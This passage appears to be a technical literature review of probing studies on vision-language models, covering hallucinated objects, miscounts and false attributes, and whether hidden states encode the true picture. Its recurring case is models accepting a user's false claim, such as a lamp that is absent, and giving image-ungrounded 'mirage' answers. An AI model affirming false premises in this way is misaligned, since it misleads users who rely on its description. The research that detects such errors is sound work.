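The researchers in both studies asked an open question or offered a list of options. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) named one wrong value, which is closer to a user's false claim. They asked yes/no questions such as "Is the jacket leather?" about objects in the VAW photographs that were labelled as lacking the attribute. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered yes for 32–47% of the false colours, 26–33% of the false states and 16–26% of the false materials.

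Zhang and colleagues then repeated each question with a plain grey image. If habit caused the errors, a model's preference for "yes" without the picture should predict its wrong answers with the picture, but the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.18. They contrast this with correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 for what they call the visual signal, which they define as the model's preference for "yes" over "no" when it has the real picture. An answer is a wrong "yes" whenever that preference is positive, so the higher correlations follow almost automatically from the definition.

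With the grey image, the models tended to reject the materials "rubber", "paper" and "leather". With a real picture of an object made of something else, Qwen affirmed these materials in 44%, 42% and 26% of cases respectively. Something in the picture changed the answer from "no" to "yes", so these errors can't be explained by habit overriding a correct perception. If the hidden states represent the surface as leather, a probe trained to recognise leather may make the same mistake as the model.

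Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last text position instead of training a probe. For the difficult materials, the average preference for one answer was about 35 times its spread near layer 17 of Qwen's 36 layers, and less than its spread at the end. They take this as a sign that good visual evidence exists in the middle layers and deteriorates later. However, their measure does not take into account which answer the lens favours, and it covers only objects that lack the material. The ratio would be just as high if the lens favoured "no" for every picture at layer 17, and that preference would contain no information about the picture, like the constant "yes" in LLaVA's middle layers.

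Some of the apparent errors are also mistakes in the labels. Of 20 objects that Qwen supposedly mistook for steel, 18 were visibly metallic, and removing such cases lowered the error rate for steel from 45.5% to 4.5%. The rates for rubber, paper and leather did not change. Veikherman and colleagues, who use the same dataset, avoid this problem by merging steel, iron and other metals into one category. But they also merge shapes, which creates new problems. An octagonal sign counts as "triangular", so a model that answers "round" is wrong only according to the label, and a probe that doesn't find "triangular" in the model's hidden states may not have missed anything.

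### Reading the true count

A count is harder to read than a colour because it isn't located at any single image token. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used edited pictures from the VLMBias benchmark that are very difficult for models, such as an ostrich with three legs. In 197 pairs of original and edited pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the originals but only 6 of the edited versions. For 131 of the 138, its answer didn't change after the edit.

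The researchers trained a probe at every layer to predict a count from 1 to 9 from the hidden state of the last prompt token. They trained on ordinary photographs in which the model had counted correctly, so the probes could not learn what editing looks like. They then tested the probes on edited pictures for which the model had given the usual number, using only intermediate layers whose probes were more than 90% accurate on held-out photographs. At least one of these probes gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

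These probes are small neural networks with two hidden layers, not linear classifiers, so the result does not show that the count lies along a direction in the hidden state. The search across layers also gives the true count several chances to exceed 50%. Some of the 49.8% and 62.5% could reflect confusion between neighbouring numbers, which could be checked by measuring how often the probe assigns more than 50% to three legs when the ostrich has its normal two. The percentages could also be too low, because a probe trained on ordinary photographs may fail on strange animals even if the model has encoded the right number.

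*RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark on counting repeated actions in video, trains a linear classifier on 1,000 labelled clips to predict a count from 1 to 20. The classifier uses the final hidden state at the last prompt token, from which the model's output layer computes its answer. On both sets of clips tested, the classifier's counts are far more accurate than the model's answers. The output layer is also linear apart from a normalisation step, so it could in principle have used the same information. Part of the difference may arise because the classifier was fitted to this exact task, while the model's answers cluster around a few numbers whatever the clip shows.

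Researchers can also get a count by adding up many simple judgements. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses boards with 19 × 19 positions, each covered by one image token, and trains a linear probe to detect whether a black stone is at a given position. Adding up the 361 results gives a "hidden number". If a board has 52 stones, the hidden number is 51 and the model answers 40, the vision part accounts for an error of 1 and the language part for an error of 11. This separates poor perception from poor counting, but it works only because the board has a fixed grid. In a photograph, one lamp may cover many image tokens, so adding up the results would count it many times.

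*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) also finds the true count in early layers, and it warns about probes that predict whether the model will make an error. Models make more counting errors in pictures with many objects, which look more crowded. A probe can therefore predict errors by detecting crowding, without any information about whether a particular answer is wrong. A probe for the count itself is less prone to this problem because it has to predict the number.

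Neither the probes of Zhou and colleagues nor the classifier in *RepProbe* can output zero, since their counts start at 1. A missing lamp is a count of zero, and a user who asks for its colour implies a count of at least one. Research on counting could be connected with research on missing objects if the training data of a count probe also included pictures with none of the named objects. The probe would then have to separate "no lamp" from "one lamp" with the same procedure that separates two legs from three.

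### From the model's expectations to a user's claim

A user who insists that a red traffic light is green supplies a false value that the model might never have produced on its own. In the studies above, wrong answers such as "yellow" for a banana's colour or "two" for an ostrich's legs come from training data, and many wrong answers in *Encoded but Unused* have no known source. The yes/no questions about materials mention a false value but don't claim that it is true.

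Part of the result carries over to false claims about attributes without a new experiment. In the models that Veikherman and colleagues tested, the image tokens come before the question, so a probe on those tokens that detects a red traffic light will detect it just as clearly when the user says the light is green. The user's claim does change which pictures the model gets wrong, because it can mislead the model about easy pictures that it would otherwise have described correctly, as Rudman and colleagues found for counts. The share of errors in which the hidden states encode the correct evidence may therefore be higher for users' false claims than the 84.4% and 70.0% found for open questions, but no one has measured it.

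The probe readings at the last prompt token do not carry over in this way. The hidden state there can depend on the user's words as well as the picture, so a sentence such as "the ostrich has two legs" could change it enough that a probe could no longer recover the true count. To test this, Zhou and colleagues would have to rerun their probes with the false number in the prompt.

A direct test could use the existing VAW photographs. Researchers would ask questions that assume a false colour, such as "Why is the traffic light green?", and keep the cases where the model accepts it. They would then apply one linear probe for the claimed colour and another for the true colour, and measure how often the true colour scores higher. They would also need to run the same probes on true claims that the model affirmed, to measure how often the probes wrongly flag a true claim as false.

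Even if a probe clearly detected false claims about attributes, that would not show that it could detect an absent object, such as the missing lamp. A false colour is easier to detect because the probe can use the object's location and a competing value, the colour actually shown. Veikherman and colleagues outline an extension to questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?" The probe would search all image tokens instead of a marked region, and it would learn from pictures labelled as containing or lacking the object. They have not tested this version, which would have neither advantage.

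## Which layers and token positions carry the signal?

When the image comes before the text, the user's claim cannot affect the hidden states at the image tokens. A signal that the claim contradicts the image can therefore form only at the tokens of the claim or later.

### What each position can contain

If a test set contains one true and one false claim about each picture, a probe on the image tokens receives the same input for both claims and gives them the same score. The true and false claims therefore have identical sets of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, no matter how well the model recognizes objects.

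A probe on the image tokens can still detect that a room has no lamp, but researchers have to choose lamps as the object to test for. They can train one probe per object and pick the one that matches the user's text. They can also skip the training and use the logit lens, because the output layer already has a direction for every word in the vocabulary. Either way, the comparison between claim and picture takes place outside the model, so a high score shows that the picture's content is readable but doesn't show whether the model ever compared it with the claim.

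For the question "What colour is the lamp beside the sofa?", the hidden states can depend on the following:

| Position | Image before text | Text before image |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | Picture only | Picture and whole question |
| "What colour is the" | Picture, but no claimed object | These words only |
| "lamp" | Picture and the mention of a lamp | Question so far, no picture |
| "beside the sofa?" | Picture, lamp and its supposed place | Question so far, no picture |
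| Last prompt token | Everything | Everything |
| Later words of the answer | Everything, plus the answer so far | Everything, plus the answer so far |

Suppose a user mentions "the lamp next to the sofa". If the room has no lamp, the mismatch can appear as early as "lamp", but if there is a lamp across the room, it can't appear before "sofa". Before the first layer, the vector for "lamp" is the same in every prompt, so a probe that beats chance there has only learned which words tend to occur in false claims. In a multi-turn conversation, the hidden states for the picture and the earlier answers stay fixed, so only the new tokens can reflect a new claim.

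Putting the text first lets the image tokens reflect the question, which is why naming an absent object raised its rank at the image tokens in the LessWrong experiment on LLaVA. A few models don't limit attention to earlier tokens. In PaliGemma, a small Google model, the image tokens and the prompt attend to each other in both directions.

In a cross-attention model, the image encoder computes its output without the text, so a probe on that output has the same limit as a probe on image tokens that precede the text. The model can represent the mismatch only at text positions, and only after the first layer that attends to the image. None of the experiments below tests this design. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) names Llama-3.2-Vision, a cross-attention model, as a target for follow-up work.

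### The first token of the answer

Zhao and colleagues used the last prompt token in 2024, since their probe's input, the scores for the first word of the answer, comes from that position. Besides deceptive questions, they tested the probe on VizWiz, a collection of photographs by blind people with spoken questions about them. Some of these questions are unanswerable because the photograph doesn't show enough detail. As a comparison, they trained probes on CLIP's image and text vectors. The AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and CLIP were:

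| Input to the probe | Unanswerable questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image only | 0.800 | 0.498 |
| CLIP, question only | 0.716 | 0.921 |
| CLIP, image and question | 0.862 | 0.912 |
| LLaVA, scores for the first token | 0.901 | 0.972 |

The token-order argument predicts the 0.498. CLIP's image vector doesn't depend on the question, and the deceptive and normal questions both concern COCO photographs, so the image alone doesn't indicate which kind of question was asked. Whether a question is unanswerable depends partly on the photograph, which explains the much higher 0.800.

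The score of 0.921 from the question alone shows how easily the deceptive questions can be identified from their wording. LLaVA's 0.972 is only 0.051 higher. Comparing the question with the image could explain that difference, but so could LLaVA's better handling of language, at least in part.

POPE is a cleaner test because its questions have the same form whether the object is present or absent. Zhao and colleagues trained probes on up to 1,000 images with six questions each. The probe trained on all 1,000 was more accurate than LLaVA's own answers, at 90.2% versus 87.0% on random objects and 89.9% versus 85.9% on popular objects. On adversarial objects, the gap was smaller, at 85.3% versus 83.7%, and a probe trained on 100 images did worse than LLaVA. These are pooled accuracies, but they suggest that for plausible absent objects, a linear probe on the first token's scores adds little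 to the model's own answer.

Probes on the second, third and later tokens of the answer did progressively worse than the probe on the first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model loses the information as it becomes more confident in its own output. A simpler possible explanation is that the scores at each position are for the next word, and after "The lamp is" that word will be a colour whether or not there is a lamp. The information may be missing from those scores but still present in earlier hidden states, which later tokens can attend to. A probe on the marker that ends the answer did about as well as one on the first token, which offers some support for this explanation, but that probe may simply be detecting the content of the answer.

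They also trained probes on the hidden states at each of LLaVA's 32 layers. These probes matched the first-token scores after about 10 layers, did as well or better in the middle layers, and did slightly worse in the last few. The dip in the last layers may reflect a difference in token position, because the first-token scores come from the last prompt token, while the hidden states come from one position later, after the model has chosen its first word.

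Later studies have mostly replaced the output scores with hidden states from chosen layers, and the detectors discussed below produce one prediction per word instead of one per question. The data have also improved. Zhao and colleagues called for datasets in which neither the text nor the image alone reveals the label, and Guo and colleagues' edited pairs of photographs come close to that.

### A bench at the image tokens

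*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* applies one probe to every position in a conversation, so image tokens can be compared with later text. LLaVA described a picture of a skateboarder and mentioned two benches that weren't there. The probe gave "bench" a high probability at some image tokens, before the model had written anything. The probability rose again around the word "benches" in the answer.

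At the image tokens, the probe's output varies from patch to patch but is fixed once the model has processed the image. At later positions, it also depends on the text so far. The paper concludes that the model's error about the object may begin when it processes the image. If so, a probe for missing objects would also be wrong at the image tokens, because the hidden states there would already resemble those for an image with a bench.

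The high score for "bench" could also result from how the training data was labeled. The labels came from LLaVA's own descriptions, so an object counted as present if the description mentioned it. The probe therefore learns to predict what LLaVA will mention, and by that standard the high score is correct. The image tokens may contain a shape that tends to make LLaVA write about benches, while another direction in the same hidden states may still separate that shape from a real bench. Testing this would require labels for what the picture contains. The rise at "benches" may also reflect only the word itself.

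The evidence is a single conversation, and the paper gives no accuracy for the probe. The result also can't show which layers carry the signal, because the probe's input joins all of them. Still, it complicates the result for the covered dogs, where probes on the image tokens nearly always detected that the dog was gone. Those dogs were hidden by a black rectangle, which is hard to mistake for a dog, but an ordinary background may well contain something that looks like a bench.

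### Detectors that judge every word

Two entries in SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition to find hallucinated passages in VLM output, tested whether a detector benefits from using more than one token position. Annotators had marked these passages in English, French, Italian and Chinese answers. In both entries, the detector reads the hidden states of a second model, which receives the picture and the finished text. This setting is quite different from the lamp case, because a model wrote the false statements and the hidden states come from another model.

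*Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a detector that uses hidden states from a Qwen3.5-VL model with 4 billion parameters. For each token, a small neural network classifies that token's hidden state paired with the previous token's. Replacing the previous state with a second copy of the current one lowered the detector's correlation with the annotators' marks by at most 0.008, which is unsurprising because the current token can already attend to the previous one. Shuffling the previous states lowered the correlation by 0.049, which Schwartz takes as evidence that they contribute. But shuffling also gives the detector misleading input, so the copy is the fairer control.

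The choice of layer made more difference. Schwartz varied the layer for the current token and measured the average correlation across the four languages:

| Layer of 32 | 0 | 6 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.333 | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.371 |

Schwartz chose layer 16 for both tokens and describes the curve as favouring the middle of the network. Scores rise up to layer 16 and then hardly change, with layer 31 only 0.001 behind. Each version was trained once, so differences this small could be due to chance. The high score at layer 0 is more striking, because the current token's vector there contains nothing about the picture. The previous token's state came from a different layer and may have supplied some visual information, but much of the score probably reflects which words annotators tend to mark.

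In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) started with a probe on the words of the answer alone, using Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then averaged the image tokens in groups and let the probe attend to these averages. They call the improvement large but don't give a figure for this step. Using more than 256 groups brought diminishing returns. Replacing the probe's final linear layer with a small neural network helped only a little.

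The words of the answer come after the image, so their hidden states could already contain whatever a detector needs from it. Direct access to the image tokens still helped, which suggests that some of the relevant information never reaches those hidden states, or reaches them in a form the probe can't use. But Ehsan and colleagues' probe has its own attention layers and can learn to compare words with image regions, so its success may reflect a comparison that the VLM itself doesn't make. The probe also mixes all of the VLM's layers, so it can't show which of them carry the signal.

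### From the vision encoder to the language layers

Theodoridis and colleagues used linear probes to detect whether an object was present, from the first layer of the vision encoder to the last layer of the language model. They used a driving simulator to make pairs of street scenes that were identical except that one contained a pedestrian or a traffic barrel, 5 to 50 metres from the camera. The prompt was "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" or "Is there a traffic barrel ahead?" They tested six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, including two versions of the same model. For each distance and layer, they trained a probe on 800 images and tested it on 100 from a different simulated town.

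They report accuracy corrected for chance. With two equally common classes and an ordinary accuracy a, this is

(a − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2a − 1

so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. In the first encoder layers, the probes were at chance. By the middle to late layers of the encoder, they were nearly perfect for objects up to 20 metres away. Beyond 30 metres they were clearly worse, and pedestrians remained easier to detect than barrels. At 30 metres, a pedestrian takes up 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image and a barrel only 34 by 43.

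For distant objects, the probes improved again in the middle layers of the language model. In Ovis2.5, the corrected accuracy for pedestrians at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last language layers. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the user's question helps, because the language model has access to it and the encoder does not.

When the image comes before the question, the question can't improve the image tokens, so any benefit from the question must appear at the last prompt token. In the language layers, the probe's input joins the average of the image tokens with the last token, and the published accuracies don't separate their contributions.

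Averaging could explain the same improvement even if the model encodes the pedestrian no better. The signal from a distant pedestrian nearly vanishes in an average over all patches. At the last token, attention can instead give most of the weight to the few patches that show the pedestrian, so a probe that gains access to this token may improve even if those patches carried a clear signal all along. A probe on the pedestrian's own patches would show how much of the gain comes from better encoding.

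Encoder and language layers don't always form a simple sequence. InternVL3.5 cuts a large image into tiles and encodes them separately. For distant objects, accuracy fell in the last encoder layers and recovered after the first few language layers, where tokens from different tiles can first exchange information. Qwen3-VL feeds features from four encoder depths into the language model, so a late language layer isn't strictly further from the picture than an early one.

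Relations became readable at later layers than presence. When probes on averaged patches had to identify which of a truck's two indicator lights was on, corrected accuracy stayed near zero throughout the encoder, then jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model at short distances. Part of the jump again comes from averaging, which discards the difference between left and right. Averaging the two halves of the image separately raised accuracy in the encoder of Ovis2.5 to about 85% at 5 metres. The encoder had preserved the position of the lit indicator, and the language layers turned this into a direct signal for "left" or "right".

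Every image in the pedestrian set is paired with the same question, so "no pedestrian", "the question names something absent" and "the right answer is no" are the same label. In most models, final-layer probes on the last token had more similar weights for pedestrians and barrels than for unrelated tasks. Theodoridis and colleagues interpret this as a shared direction for presence. The direction could equally separate "yes" from "no", because both questions take those answers.

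### Differences between architectures

Mann and colleagues compared the best probe layer in three models on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions. Their probe predicts whether the model's answer is correct, not whether the object is absent. These targets coincide for "yes" answers, which are wrong when the object is absent, but not for "no" answers, which are wrong when it is present. Scores on the "yes" answers alone would therefore show how well the probe detects false confirmations, but the reported scores combine both kinds of answer.

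| Model | Chosen layer | Relative depth | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31 of 32 | 0.97 | 0.956 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 15 of 18 | 0.83 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25 of 28 | 0.89 | 0.971 |

The layers were chosen on separate validation data, and the final test contained only 200 questions, a fifth of the total. Qwen2-VL answered 87.4% of POPE questions correctly, so its AUROC is based on about 25 errors.

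The result for LLaVA is also hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' earlier one. If a probe can identify which yes/no answers are wrong, reversing those answers corrects them. With an AUROC of 0.956 and the error rate that Zhao and colleagues measured, the corrected accuracy can be roughly estimated at above 90%. Zhao and colleagues' probe reached only 85.3% on the adversarial questions. The cause of the gap is unclear, because the two studies used different layers and training data, and Mann and colleagues don't specify the probe's token position in their method section.

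Mann and colleagues attribute PaliGemma's weak result to its combining image and text earlier. They base this on the layer where the logit lens shows the right answer pulling ahead of its competitors, which is layer 24 of 32 in LLaVA, 14 of 18 in PaliGemma and 27 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. The relative depths are 0.75, 0.78 and 0.96, so PaliGemma is no earlier than LLaVA by this measure. It does reach its largest margin sooner, at layer 14, while LLaVA's margin keeps growing until layer 31.

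They also call LLaVA a "late-fusion" model and the other two "early-fusion", and report that LLaVA's signal depends on a few neurons while the signal in the other two is spread across many. But switching off the five neurons with the largest probe weights in LLaVA lowered accuracy by only 2 points on 200 questions, a net change of four answers. The labels are also doubtful, because PaliGemma, like LLaVA, sends the output of a separate vision encoder through a small connecting network into the language model. A clearer difference is that PaliGemma's image tokens can attend to the question, but comparing three models that also differ in size, training and encoder can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

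### Why the best layer moves

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM can see?*, found that the best layers for detecting an object come much earlier. They gave the model a picture, a request to describe it, and an answer they had written, "The image contains" followed by the name of an object. For each of 32 layers, they trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of this answer to detect whether the object was really there. The training set had 1,200 balanced pairs of present and absent objects from COCO.

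As in the lamp case, the text in this setup asserts an object that may be missing, but the assertion is in the model's answer rather than the user's message. One test used objects that LLaVA-1.5 had named in its own captions, so every absent object was one the model had hallucinated. The best of the 32 probes had a reported accuracy of around 80%, though selecting the best probe may inflate the figure slightly. Accuracy was higher in the earlier layers and then gradually declined. A version of LLaVA with higher image resolution did better on absent objects, as one would expect if some of the errors come from poor vision.

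The decline seems to contradict both the driving study, where presence stayed readable through the last layer, and Mann and colleagues' probes, which worked best in the last fifth of the network. The difference may depend on what the model has to predict next. After "Is there a pedestrian ahead?", the model has to produce "yes" or "no", so the last layers need information about whether the pedestrian is present. "The image contains a lamp" is already a complete sentence, so the next word depends much less on whether the lamp exists, and the last layers may replace that information with something more useful for predicting the next word.

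This would also explain why scores fall at later tokens of LLaVA's answers, and why they peak in the middle layers in *CLOSE*, which uses object names inside captions. Schwartz's detector fits this explanation less well, because its scores barely drop towards the last layer even though the next word seldom depends on whether the current one is a hallucination. One could test this directly by putting the same claim about the same picture at the end of a yes/no question and in the middle of a longer message, then comparing the layer curves.

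The results with usable layer information are:

| Source | Model | Position | Target | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Six small VLMs | Averaged patches in the vision encoder | Nearby object present | Middle to late encoder |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Six small VLMs | Averaged image tokens plus last prompt token | Distant object present | Middle of the language model onwards |
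| Wang and colleagues | 32-layer VLM | End of a statement naming the object | Object present | Earlier layers, no exact figure |
| Zhao and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | First token of the answer | Unanswerable or deceptive question | From about 0.3, slightly worse at the end |
| Schwartz | Qwen3.5-VL-4B | Each word of a supplied answer | Hallucinated passage | 0.5 to 0.97, nearly flat |
| Mann and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B, Qwen2-VL-7B | Not specified | Model's answer correct | 0.97, 0.83, 0.89 |

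Probes can usually read facts about the picture early, often before the language model begins, if the object is large enough. Signals that depend on both text and picture come later. The best evidence for this order is the late peak of Hua and colleagues' agreement probe, because they measured the image, the caption and the agreement between them in the same models. The table alone can't establish the order, because its rows differ in position, target and model at once.

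No single layer is best in every case. If a user claims that an image contains a lamp, the natural positions to probe first are the word "lamp" and the last prompt token. A lamp probe on the image tokens is also useful. If only this probe detects that the lamp is missing, the probes could read the image's content but not its conflict with the claim.

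## Could the probe be reading something other than the object's absence?

A linear probe uses whatever separates the two groups of hidden states it was trained on. If questions about missing lamps are worded differently from questions about visible ones, or if the pictures without lamps are unusual in some other way, the probe can score well without detecting whether a lamp is present. Researchers can test for such a cue by removing it from the data, or by measuring how well the cue alone predicts the label.

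### The wording of the question or the answer

The style of a text can reveal the label, as it probably did with GPT-4's deceptive questions in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The object's name can also reveal it. If researchers choose absent objects at random from a list of categories, rare objects such as toasters will almost always be absent, because few photographs contain one. In POPE's "popular" questions, the absent objects are all common, so a rare name instead indicates that the object is present.

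Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, designed their training data to reduce wording cues. They study "mirages", answers that sound as if they describe the picture but aren't based on it. They put each question to a model with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image a mirage. If, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer, they labelled the answer given with the image a non-mirage. They left out ambiguous cases.

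GPT-4o-mini then rephrased each question four times without changing its meaning. For some questions, the new wording changed the label. Ben-Levi and colleagues took one pair of answers with opposite labels from each of these questions. Both answers in a pair were to the same image and nearly the same question. They kept two models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, and three benchmarks covering radiology, other medical questions and college-level subjects.

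They trained probes on four kinds of activations: the hidden states, the outputs of the attention step, the outputs of single attention heads and the outputs of the feed-forward step. For comparison, they trained a naive Bayes classifier that sees only which words and word pairs occur in the answer. These are the accuracies on all three benchmarks combined, using the hidden states:

| Training data | Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Words of the answer |
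|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Ovis | 72.2% | 72.8% | 64.9% |
| Pairs | Qwen | 61.2% | 60.4% | 52.2% |
| All examples | Ovis | 71.4% | 70.1% | 75.7% |
| All examples | Qwen | 59.0% | 72.7% | 72.8% |

The evidence for a linear signal that goes beyond wording comes only from the paired training data. With that data, the linear probe outperforms the word classifier on every benchmark, and a neural network does barely better than the linear probe. When the training data is unpaired, the linear probe does worse than the word classifier on every benchmark, and on Qwen the neural network scores 7 to 14 points higher than the linear probe.

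Even there, the evidence is moderate. The paired sets are small, with 164 examples for Ovis and 738 for Qwen, which limits what the word classifier can learn. The probes mostly use hidden states averaged over the tokens of the finished answer, and these encode tone and sentence structure that a list of words omits. A stricter baseline would run the same model on the finished text without the picture and train the same probe on the resulting hidden states. The best attention heads scored up to 81% on pairs, but Ben-Levi and colleagues chose them by their test accuracy.

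With paired training, the highest-scoring probes, at 71% to 97% on the individual benchmarks, used the difference between the model's hidden states with and without the image. The labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image. If the run without the image includes the answer the model gave in that run, such a probe partly recomputes the label.

Detecting a mirage, an answer that is not based on the picture, also differs from detecting that a claimed object is absent. A model may say that a living room contains a sofa because most living rooms do, and this is a mirage even if the sofa is there. It may also mistake a plant for a lamp and falsely confirm the lamp, but that answer is based on the picture, so it is not a mirage. Only one answer in each pair is a mirage, but both concern the same picture, so a perfect detector of absence would give them the same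 label and be right about exactly one.

The method carries over if researchers keep the question fixed and change the picture, as Guo and colleagues did, and apply the probe before the model starts its answer.

For yes/no questions, the model's answer alone is a strong baseline. *Encoded but Disconnected* trains a logistic regression on 24 measurements, such as output scores and attention summaries, to sort errors into its three classes. The regression correctly classifies 82.5% of LLaVA's errors, compared with 62.5% for a rule that uses only the model's yes or no answer. But for Qwen and InternVL3, the rule reaches 93% to 94%, while the regression reaches only 68.0% and 79.7%. The rule does well because the class definitions depend on the model's answer.

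### What the question gives away

A neutrally worded question can still narrow down the answer. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, tested this with synthetic pictures and four tasks: naming the colour of a marked shape, finding the side with more dots, locating one shape relative to another, and identifying a partly hidden shape. They averaged the hidden states of the image tokens at each layer of two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4 models and trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer. As a control, they ran the models without an image and trained the same kind of classifier on the question tokens.

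The question-only classifier stayed near chance on the first three tasks but did better on the hidden shapes, because the question about them lists four candidates. A random guess among the dataset's six shapes is right 17% of the time, but the true shape is always one of the four listed, so a random guess from the list is right 25% of the time.

The classifier on the image tokens beat the question-only classifier at most layers, so the candidate list can't explain its success. If the image comes before the question, the list couldn't have affected the image tokens anyway. The question-only control matters more for a probe at the word "lamp" or at the last prompt token.

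In the lamp case, researchers would run the same questions without the picture and retrain the probe at the same token. If the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.80 with the question alone and 0.90 with the picture added, the difference of 0.10 doesn't measure the picture's contribution, because the question and the picture may carry some of the same information. A more informative test would compare absent and present objects among questions that get similar scores from the text-only probe, much as *CLOSE* does with the model's probability of "yes".

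If the target is a conflict and the dataset fully crosses claims with pictures, then by the exclusive-or argument neither the claim alone nor the picture alone should predict the label better than chance. A simpler model can also serve as the baseline. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, a study of chest X-rays by Eldagla and ElShafei (2026), a linear probe on VLMs separates matched from mismatched inputs better than a simple CLIP model does.

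### A picture that is too easy to recognise

Hong and Quan's linear probe recognised black pictures almost without error both in Qwen3-VL-32B, which hardly ever invented an answer about them, and in Molmo2-4B, which nearly always did. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't predict which models will invent an answer.

In eight of the nine models, the probe was already at least 99.6% accurate at the first layer, so recognising a black picture takes very little processing. Replacing the black pictures with random noise gave the same near-perfect separation. This rules out darkness as the only cue, but noise is also very easy to tell from a photograph.

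Hong and Quan's probes compare real pictures only with black ones and noise, but their data include pictures that would make a harder test. For each question, they chose an unrelated photograph from the same collection that contained none of the objects in the question. Models shown these photographs asserted an object that wasn't there in 9.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) to 54.2% (Pixtral-12B) of cases, which is close to the lamp case. Because the matching and unrelated photographs come from the same collection, a probe could make little use of brightness or texture to tell them apart.

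The current version of their study corrects four earlier ones, which had misclassified many refusals. To decide whether a model had invented an answer, Hong and Quan originally compared the probability of its response with that of a fixed refusal sentence. A model's own response is nearly always more probable than the fixed sentence, even when it is a refusal. As a result, they put 4,299 refusals in the class of cases where a model registers the black picture but invents an answer anyway. The correction reduced that class from 75.9% to 28.1% of all cases. The probe accuracies and the rates of invented answers stayed the same, but Hong and Quan withdrew the claim that their probes show that the models preserve the relevant visual evidence and then ignore it.

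Edited photographs can introduce a subtler cue. In Guo and colleagues' main dataset, only the pictures without the object are edited, so a probe could learn to detect traces of the editing. A simple check is to ask about an object that was left in the edited picture, such as the sofa when only the lamp was removed. A probe that detects editing will wrongly classify the sofa as absent. Another useful check is to test the probe on unedited photographs, where Zhou's distance probe for building sites did little better than guessing.

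### Position and repetition in captions

Detectors that check a caption's words for hallucinations can rely on a word's position. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 COCO photographs and compared the real objects it named with the hallucinated ones. Hallucinated objects tended to come later in the caption, and the model usually mentioned them only once, whereas it often repeated real objects.

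These patterns predict errors fairly well without any information from inside the model:

| Information available to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position and repetition | 0.817 |
| Attention and output scores | 0.921 |
| Both | 0.935 |
| Neither | 0.501 |

The detector with neither kind of information was still 84.6% accurate, because most of the objects in the captions are real. Attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer, so the second row doesn't show what the model's internals contribute apart from position.

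Position can even reverse an apparent result. Averaged over whole captions, LLaVA pays more attention to the image when it names real objects than when it names hallucinated ones. At most individual positions, however, hallucinated objects receive as much attention as real ones or more. Some made-up numbers show how both can be true:

| | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Share of objects that come early | Average attention |
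|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 10 | 4 | 80% | 8.8 |
| Hallucinated objects | 11 | 5 | 20% | 6.2 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention than real ones both early and late, but their average is lower because most of them come late, when attention is low for every object (Simpson's paradox).

Zohrabi and colleagues measured how much a detector depends on such cues by selecting unusual cases, with hallucinated objects at positions 10 to 30 and real ones at positions 110 to 130. A detector trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 52.7%, close to guessing. Their own method separates the two kinds of evidence. It trains one classifier on data balanced so that position and repetition no longer predict the label, and another on position and repetition alone. If f and g are the probabilities these classifiers give that an object is real, the combined probability is

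p = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

When the balanced classifier is undecided, f is 0.5 and p equals g. The method reached 62.3% on the unusual cases, better than the ordinary detector but far below its 90.0% on typical captions.

HaloProbe uses a small neural network on attention and output scores, not a linear probe on hidden states. But hidden states usually also encode position, so a linear probe on caption words could rely on position too. This confound hardly affects POPE, because the object's name comes at almost the same place in every question. To avoid it in longer user messages, researchers would have to put true and false claims in the same places.

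### Memorised objects and memorised rooms

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise which objects are usually absent. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. For the lamp case, researchers would give each object a random label, such as 1 for lamps and 0 for magazines, and use the same labels in training and testing. These labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so the probe can predict them only by memorising the label for each object's name. COCO has only 80 object categories, so a linear probe on a hidden state with several thousand entries may well succeed. If it does, it could also memorise which objects are usually absent, so researchers need to make each object present as often as it is absent.

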